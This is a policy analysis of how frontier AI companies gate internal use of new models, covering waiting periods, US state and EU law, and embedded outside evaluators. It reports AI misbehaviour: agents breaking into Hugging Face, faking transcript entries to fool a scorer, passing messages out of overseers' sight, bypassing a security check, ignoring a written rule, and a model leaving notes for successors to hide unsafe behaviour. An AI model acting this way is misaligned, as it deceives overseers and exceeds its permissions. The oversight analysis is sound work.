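Stix and colleagues asked companies in 2025 to extend their safety policies to internal use. A company would test a highly advanced model for scheming and check its controls before staff used it. Each person's level of access would depend on what they needed, and might require security clearance. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise the decisions. Before internal use began, the company would also share a description of the model and its safeguards with cleared staff and government agencies. It would prepare emergency plans with governments too. Stix and colleagues expect every measure to have gaps, so they recommend using several at once.

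These ideas come partly from the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which can restrict who may handle something inside an organisation. The proposal is mild because the company would run the tests and judge the results itself, with no minimum time for either. But limiting who may use a model is an advantage over a simple waiting period, after which everyone gets access on the same day.

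In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation and presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began using a new frontier model internally. Regulators could block a use that posed an unacceptable risk. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, would apply only to much more capable models and would exempt safety work.

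The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested allowing only AIs trained at least nine months ago to carry out AI research or assist with it, according to a rule quoted by annawang.

Another version would let a company use a model for its own AI research only after releasing it to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* favours this in a footnote, at least for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. Giving the model to a few selected partners wouldn't count as release. The post adds that a model too dangerous to use either inside or outside the company might also be too dangerous to train.

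Mythos Preview shows roughly how much these rules differ. The dates below count from 24 February, when staff first had access. The true dates would be somewhat earlier for rules that count from the end of training.

| Rule | What it blocks | When Mythos Preview could have started that work |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Internal use | Once the company was satisfied with the tests and controls |
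| Anthropic, 14 days | Research to make later models more capable | 10 March |
| annawang, 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Everything except safety testing | 6 March, or 25 May with a 90-day wait |
| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | Work on later frontier models, except safety work | 25 April to 25 May |
| AI Futures Project, nine months | AI research | 24 November |
| *Beware delaying public deployment* | AI research by models that can nearly or fully automate it | After public release, which Anthropic did not plan |

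Under the nine-month rule, Anthropic's researchers would often have to work with older models than its customers use. By 24 November the company had already released Mythos 5.2. The ranking of these rules by strictness is approximate. annawang's wait is shorter than Anthropic's at first but blocks far more work, and a release-first rule would cause no delay if a company released its model at once.

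### What a wait would cost

A wait makes staff use an older model than the company could otherwise give them. If frontier models gain about 15 points a year on an index such as Epoch's, the average gap is:

points lost = 15 × days of waiting / 365

The second column of results uses a rate 1.9 times as high, to match METR's estimate for Anthropic.

| Wait | At 15 points a year | At 28.5 points a year |
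|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 14 days | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 90 days | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Nine months | 11 | 21 |

At the slower rate, waiting 10 days means losing progress equal to about a twentieth of the 8-point jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and waiting nine months means losing more than the full 8 points.

These figures are averages, but capability jumps with each new model. If a company finishes a model every 120 days, each is about 5 points better than the last at the slower rate. With a 10-day wait, staff are 5 points behind the newest model for 10 days and level with it for the other 110, so on average they are 0.4 points behind. A researcher who needs the new model during those 10 days is behind by the full 5 points.

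The sum also can't show how long a wait would delay later models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

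Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would be needed to reach the level of ability that worries him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. If Gould and Bostock are right, the real delay would be shorter, because the 84-day total assumes that all progress stops during every wait. Their estimate of 37 days comes from a single model of a process nobody has observed, so it shouldn't be taken as precise, but their reason for expecting a modest delay is convincing.

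Index points are also a poor measure of how useful a model is for research. A small gain in reliability can matter a lot if it lets an agent finish a task that would otherwise need a person. But a wait sets the company back less if it would have spent some of that time testing anyway, or if safety work is exempt. The sum also leaves out the benefits of waiting, such as finding a fault before the model has written thousands of changes to the company's code.

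Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A 14-day wait would slow AI development very little, but two weeks of testing could still be worth having. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, which gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is about 28 calendar days, twice Anthropic's wait and nearly three times annawang's starting figure.

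### Would a wait slow safety work?

Safety researchers also need new models, to study them and to help with experiments. Exempting all safety research, as Anthropic does, lets this work continue but also gives an unexamined model some of the most sensitive work in the company. annawang's exemption, only for testing, is safer in this respect but would leave other safety researchers with the older model for a while. A 10-day delay seems minor, but a nine-month delay would be serious, especially if attackers or rival developers had newer models.

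Using a model internally also helps the company find out how it behaves. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts this but favors using the model first where less is at stake than in AI research. Anthropic's rule allows roughly that, because staff can give the model other work during the 14 days. Anthropic could improve on this by using that time to look for faults and delaying the research work if it found any.

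### Companies that don't wait

Early access to a strong model can be a big advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex. He wrote that Astra, before its general release, was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage, and that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months. He was also promoting a new product, and his claim about plans did not cover OpenAI's research as a whole. Still, a company that waited 90 days while its competitors used their new models at once would have good reason to worry.

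A law covering every frontier company would remove most of this disadvantage among domestic rivals, though not against developers abroad. Gould and Bostock's result also suggests that the disadvantage is smaller than it looks, because the company that waits keeps using its previous model. For the same reason, the wait would do less to slow AI development. Someone who thinks a short wait would barely slow development therefore can't also claim that it would greatly harm the company that adopts it.

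Critics of Amodei's plan want much more than a waiting period. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Such a system would stay banned however long its developer waited and whatever its test results.

### Pressure to release too early

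If a company could use only released models for research, it would have a strong reason to release them before testing was complete. Holding a model back would then lose it research time as well as the sales it already loses. According to TechTrenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June.

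*Beware delaying public deployment* supports earlier release. It argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand AI, and that checking a model just before release is too late if a misaligned predecessor built it. The post tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use.

That is a good argument against a gate that applies only to the public, but a less convincing one for releasing a model as soon as possible. The post suggests that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, but its partners would then have lost their head start in finding flaws in their software. Release also helps competitors with their own AI research, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback.

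A fixed wait creates a milder version of the same pressure. With a 60-day wait starting on 24 February, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview to build later models until 25 April, 18 days after it announced the model for partners. If the rule covered only the developer's own staff, a partner could have used the model for AI research first. So it would make sense to apply the wait to customers' AI research too, although this would be harder to enforce.

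### Calling ordinary work a test

To tell testing from use, it is more useful to look at what happens to a model's output than at the task it was given. An engineer who wants to use a new model during the wait could ask it to repair a real program and call this a test of its programming. The engineer may be partly right, since realistic tests should resemble real work. But the company has used the model, not just tested it, if the repaired program leaves the sandbox and goes into the shared codebase. The same would apply to training data and experimental results.

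But a written rule may not be enough. TechTrenches gives a small example from the author's own work, where a coding agent twice ignored a written rule in capital letters and uploaded code to a remote server. The author argues that software has to enforce the rules that matter, and this applies to people in a hurry as well as agents. A company's systems could check a model's hash and refuse to connect it to shared code until the wait was over.

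### Faults that take time to appear

A short wait will miss faults that are slow to appear, as annawang recognises. Faults that involve groups of agents, long tasks or a model's memory of earlier work are harder to find quickly, so the wait might have to become longer as models improve.

A short test can miss a rare but serious fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault appears at random, on average once in every 1,000 days of work by an agent. A test with 50 agents has about a 39% chance of revealing it in 10 days (500 agent-days) and about a 99% chance in 90 days (4,500 agent-days). If the test misses the fault and the company then starts 30,000 agents, the fault will appear about 30 times on the first day.

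Running 450 agents for 10 days would give the same 99% chance as running 50 for 90 days, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only after three weeks of continuous work. Running more agents at once is also more dangerous if the sandbox fails. It is probably best for the company to start with a small group of staff, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and to allow more agents and wider permissions only after a period without serious faults.

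### A fixed wait or a decision based on evidence?

annawang's central rule sets a minimum wait of 10 days but no passing score. Suppose a company has one harmless model and one that regularly deceives its users. The rule delays the harmless model for no benefit, and it lets staff use the deceptive one on the eleventh day unless somebody acts on the test results. A rule based on evidence could let staff use the first model after two days and block the second for as long as necessary.

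The evidence-based gate is clearly better if the company judges the evidence well. But the people who decide will know that thousands of colleagues are waiting for a better tool and that competitors may already have one. Since safety cases for AI still fall short of OpenAI's own ideal, they will often be able to argue that a worrying result doesn't matter. thezvi doubts that requiring tests or audits will achieve much unless a bad result has consequences.

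A fixed wait protects the testers' time, because finishing a four-week evaluation in four days wouldn't let staff use the model any sooner. A date is also much easier to check than a judgement about a model's alignment.

A minimum wait and a test work better together. A company could wait at least 28 days, in line with the EU's 20 business days, and then open the model to a small group only if the evidence was good enough. At 15 points a year, the minimum wait would set the company back by a little over 1 point, or a little over 2 at the faster rate. The company would still have to be willing to withhold the model after 28 days if the evidence fell short, and an auditor who holds only a hash could confirm that the company had waited but not that it had tested the model properly.

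## What does the law require before a model is released?

The waits and safety reviews that AI companies now apply to internal use are voluntary. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois cover models before release, but they mainly require a company to describe its safety practices and report serious incidents. The company decides how good those practices have to be. The EU's AI Act could require more, though it isn't settled whether the Act applies to a model that only its developer's staff use.

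### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened an expert group, which recommended starting with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

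New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws now require the same safety frameworks and public reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

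The New York text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it covers training, stored weights and internal use. But the harm has to be very large. The model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

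- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to a company once it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 calculations to do so, including those for reinforcement learning. The main duties on internal use apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

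The law defines a "frontier model" as one that somebody has already trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If a 100-day run uses 2 × 10^26 calculations at a steady rate, the model passes that limit on day 50. Checkpoints from the first half of the run arguably aren't frontier models yet, although a thief would find the checkpoint from day 49 almost as useful as the one from day 51.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and manages catastrophic risks from internal use. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither state's law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out, so a company can argue that daily use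 by a few dozen researchers doesn't qualify.

The company also sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. It has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to a third party other than an outside evaluator.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
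| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, but only if the public finds out, and both states keep incident reports and summaries on internal use confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's yearly reports start in 2028 and will contain only anonymised, combined information.

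### Companies write their own standards

A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied with the law. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind SB 53, told Transformer that the state laws do not require safety practices to meet a minimum level of quality. The company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

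The laws make a large developer's promises more binding, because it breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. But this also gives its lawyers a reason to promise less and to use vague wording that is harder to violate.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers some internal models, but only for the risk that they get around oversight. Under the state laws, that is only one example of the internal risks a framework must address. Another is that an employee could use a helpful-only model to plan a biological attack, and OpenAI's description of the framework's scope seems to leave this out. OpenAI is more specific about how it protects unreleased weights, for example with encryption and continuous monitoring.

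In California, a single AI Science Advisor reviews the quarterly summaries. If a summary describes something alarming, the advisor can alert the attorney general, but not even the governor can order the company to change what it is doing, according to Transformer. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the summaries public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after fierce opposition from companies.

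Quarterly summaries can also come too late. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a company files a summary every 91 days and begins a 42-day period of internal use on a random day, there is a 54% chance (1 − 42/91) that the whole period falls between two filings.

Illinois' SB 315 also has provisions on internal use, and it adds independent audits. From January 2028, auditors will examine whether a company follows its own safety plan, though not whether the plan is adequate. That is still an improvement on California, where the state mostly has to rely on what the company tells it. New York could go further without passing another law, because its Department of Financial Services can issue regulations. Transformer notes that these could specify what companies must include in their reports.

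### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

Only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In a post quoted by Transformer, Mackenzie Arnold called the break-in perhaps the most striking AI security incident so far. He wrote that it "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" for reporting under any of the three state laws, and the wording of New York's law mostly supports him.

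| What New York counts as a critical safety incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No known death or injury, and no known theft of a frontier model's weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Nowhere near 50 casualties, and no known damage close to $1 billion |
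| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no known death or injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The rule on deception doesn't apply to behaviour in a test designed to bring that behaviour out. OpenAI probably couldn't rely on this exception, because ExploitGym tested hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company.

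It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. They expected the scorer to check the record of their work and looked for a way to fool that check, and some faked entries in their transcripts. A regulator could call this an attempt to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a scorer isn't a safety monitor and that the check never existed.

The attack would also have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. About 700 agents carried out a cyberattack without human approval, and the law's definition lists autonomous cyberattacks. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to pass a test and came nowhere near causing $1 billion in damage.

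A regulator could therefore reasonably argue that the attack was reportable. But Arnold is probably right about the practical result, because the company makes the first judgement and has good arguments for not reporting. California shares New York's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could make much the same arguments there.

If the attack had been reportable, the deadlines would have made little difference to the public. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July. It would have had until about 23 July to report it under New York's rule and 4 August under California's.

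The definition matters more for incidents that nobody outside the company notices. One of OpenAI's unreleased models got around a security check and told its user that it had done so. It didn't deceive or hurt anyone, so the incident falls outside all four categories, however worrying the behaviour was.

Under New York's definition, the theft of a model's weights isn't a critical safety incident until it leads to death or injury. Someone could steal every checkpoint a company has, and the state would learn of it too late to warn anyone. Removing the condition about death or injury from that part of the definition would fix this. It would add little work for companies, since thefts of frontier weights should be rare.

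### Does EU law cover internal use?

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems, which combine a model with components such as tools and a user interface. The Act applies to a system when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting it into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the Act's article on scope mentions only placing them on the market. On a quick reading, the Act therefore doesn't cover a model that a company keeps to itself.

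Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act covers most internal use anyway. Pistillo, who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, accepts that the question is open. His argument has three steps:

1. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work, so the company builds it into a system.
2. When the company gives that system to staff in the EU, it puts the system into service for its own use.
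3. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

Suppose an American company finishes training a model in March and gives its engineers in Paris a programming agent based on it in April. On Pistillo's reading, the model falls under the Act from April, even if the company never sells it.

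The most serious objection comes from the same recital, and Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption is unlikely to cover a model that writes most of the code for a company's products. It is more likely to cover one that only runs experiments for a product several years away, which is close to the use that critics fear most.

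Recitals are also weaker than articles, because they can help a court interpret the law but can't override it. Pistillo relies on this principle when he sets aside a different recital that would widen the research exemption. His use of Recital 97 is reasonable because that recital clarifies a term in the article without contradicting it, but a court could still decide that "placing on the market" should keep its ordinary meaning.

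A company could also try to avoid the Act by keeping the model away from its European staff. This might not be enough, because the Act can apply to a system abroad if someone uses its output in the EU. For example, the Act could still apply if the Paris engineers worked with research results that the model had produced in California.

### The exemptions for research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market. This seems to cover much of what happens during pre-training, reinforcement learning and testing, though Pistillo thinks it is unclear exactly which activities qualify.

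Article 2(6) of the Act exempts systems and models that a company has specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research. AI companies might argue that using a model to develop its successor is scientific research. Pistillo disagrees, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the resulting system goes into use.

He borrows from the EU's law on chemicals to distinguish scientific research from product research. That law defines scientific research as work done in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it counts work to scale up production as product research. By analogy, training a deliberately flawed model to study deception would be scientific research, but finding a way to train commercial models on fewer chips would be product research.

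The analogy is useful for clear cases, but it doesn't provide an AI equivalent of the one-tonne limit. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. Purpose is also hard to judge in advance. A company might, out of curiosity, study a new way for models to learn and then build its next product on it.

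### What the EU's code of practice adds

Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess the most serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. This is closer to a condition on training than anything in the state laws, but the code lets each company define acceptable risk. A company may not know during training whether it will release a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the safest approach is to follow the code from the start.

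The code also requires a detailed report on each model, including how the company has used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. According to Kwon and Casper, this report is due only when a company places the model on the market. For models kept inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures. If Pistillo is right that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the company would have to submit the full report for those models too.

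The code's rules on incidents are broader than the state laws. They cover serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases the model. The Hugging Face attack seems to be covered. The argument for coverage is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, than for the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI could say that it was only testing the research model.

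### Should the law set minimum standards?

One argument for keeping developers' legal duties light is the need for secrecy. A full account of an unreleased model could reveal how the company trained it, and a government office that collected such accounts from every developer would be an attractive target for spies. But Kwon and Casper point out that regulators already handle similar secrets in other fields. American nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors who see live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans and results to regulators before and during testing.

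A better argument is that it is uncertain what the law should require. If lawmakers had copied OpenAI's 2023 rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute, the law would already be out of date. It is also hard to say where research ends and use begins. A law that treats every experiment as use would burden harmless research, while one with a wide research exemption would be easy to exploit. New York's lawmakers presented their Act mainly as a way to inform the government and the public, which makes sense if nobody yet knows which standards would work.

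Checking a company's claims also takes experts, secure facilities and the company's time, and deeper inspections cost more. In California, one person reviews the summaries, which is cheap but can't provide much of a check.

These arguments are fairly strong against writing particular tests into law, but much weaker against requirements that don't depend on unsettled science, such as which evaluation best predicts danger. A state could require companies to report any theft of frontier weights, and any case in which a model breaks into another organisation's systems, whatever the damage. It could also require them to keep tamper-proof records of what their models do.

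Kwon and Casper suggest other ways to decide when stronger duties should start. The duties could depend on how the company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. They could also start when the total computation used to run the model passes a threshold. A computation threshold is easier to check but can miss the danger, since five people using a helpful-only model might need very little computation. An assessment every three months can also miss gradual change if a company adds tools and extra training in small steps that it considers too minor to report.

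Regulators also have to know that a model exists. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But officials would need to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. New York requires large developers to register and to renew every two years, so the state knows who they are but not which models they have. Requiring them to include a confidential list of internal models above a set level of ability would be a modest change.

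Otherwise, California depends largely on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and large companies must let them raise concerns anonymously and update them monthly on the investigation. An engineer on another team who sees a model misbehave may not have the same protection. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

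## Can outsiders check what happens inside the companies?

Regulators mostly have to rely on what AI companies tell them. Independent evaluators can check some of it, but until 2026 they worked almost entirely from outside the companies. They usually tested a nearly finished model through an API, an interface that let their software send requests to the model while the company kept the weights on its own computers.

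METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which appeared on 26 June. The next day, OpenAI's staff found agents in a hacking test passing messages to one another. This was one of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part. METR couldn't have seen those messages through an API because the agents sent them through a service inside OpenAI.

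### What a test through an API misses

Evaluators can learn little about how training changed a model from its final checkpoint alone. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what the scorer rewards over what the user asked for. Evaluators need several checkpoints from the same run to see such a trend, and by the time the last one is ready, the model may already have caused harm.

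The danger of internal use also depends on the company's procedures, such as what permissions it gives agents and whether anyone acts on an alert. Outside testers can't see these procedures through an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring while working inside the company. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A company could build a replica of its systems for outside testers, but it would have to keep the replica up to date, and the testers would struggle to confirm that it was accurate.

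Some models recognise when they are being tested, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's inner workings. Company records of a model's everyday work would also help. A model repairing an engineer's code has less reason to suspect a test, so the record of that work is better evidence of how it normally behaves.

### Seven choices

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Charnock and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation GovAI, break the design of an embedded evaluation into seven choices.

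| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any of the company's systems and practices | Start with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment |
| Information | Computer systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with a specific reason for any refusal |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
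| Timing | When the company chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| Disclosure | Anything from silence to a detailed report | A detailed public report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | To nobody, a senior employee, the board or a government | A senior employee first, then the board if a concern is serious or unresolved, and eventually government |

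The researchers chose the three starting areas because they are central to the risks of internal use and hard to check from outside. They leave the protection of weights for later, which is a significant gap because a release test does very little to address theft.

They recommend continuous assessment because companies often change their models and permissions. With quarterly reports alone, the public might not hear for three months about a serious fault that appeared the day after a report, so the evaluators also need a quick way to raise it with someone who can act.

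Companies worry that evaluators will leak secrets, and outside access is a weakness. The online group that reached Mythos Preview did so partly through a contractor's access. Remote testing adds risk because the company has to issue login details that work over the internet, while an evaluator on site can use a company computer in a locked room. Contracts can also make evaluators wait before joining a competitor, much as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking pay from a bank they supervised. An AI company's own engineers may be free to join a competitor at once, so an evaluator could be the smaller risk.

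Legal exposure is harder to avoid. An American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and evaluators' findings could become evidence against the company that invited them. A rival that refused assessment would have no such report to hand over. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before publication. This seems a bad idea, because a company would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst. Requiring assessments of every frontier company would better address the unfairness to those that volunteer.

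### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest so far to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

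Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR's November report on research acceleration was an early sign of what evaluators can learn with such access, even after redactions.

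Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

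"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He is right that six people could not do a complete audit. If each evaluator spent ten minutes on each record of agents' work, six could read 288 records in an eight-hour day, while Anthropic has run about 30,000 agents at once. If 1% of the records contained misbehaviour, a random sample of 288 would have a 94% chance of including at least one such record. If only 1 in 10,000 did, the chance would be 3%. A small team can therefore find common problems by reading, but it needs automated searches to find rare ones. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI agents that did most of this searching made mistakes.

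### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's is the most ambitious. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

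- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

There is already some reason to doubt the first claim. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If accurate, this is firmer evidence than the Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, about notes on escaping OpenAI's constraints. It still doesn't establish that training rewarded the behaviour, so Apollo needs the training records.

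Apollo will get relevant code and data, as well as records of reinforcement learning, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction sensibly protects against rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control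 over findings that depend on what employees say. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI says in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two organisations also plan a broader assessment of monitoring but haven't agreed on its scope.

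Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December checking how good OpenAI's alignment evaluations are. It will see at least one internal-only model. Such models are the reason embedded evaluators are needed, but Transluce can't publish results about them, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can read the report before release and request redactions, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The two organisations intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

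Goodfire's analysis of models in training is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, which seems right. The analysis may make the models safer, but it is a weak check on OpenAI.

### Is this employee-like access?

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, no agreement covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

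Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of some evaluation teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.) The complaint about interviews is stronger than the one about approving evaluators. In international nuclear inspections, too, a state must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. But an evaluator who can speak only to approved employees may never meet an employee who knows about a problem.

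OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and had a way to get official statements about what they had learned informally. The lack of a standard is a poor excuse for weaker terms, because OpenAI could have copied the terms Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

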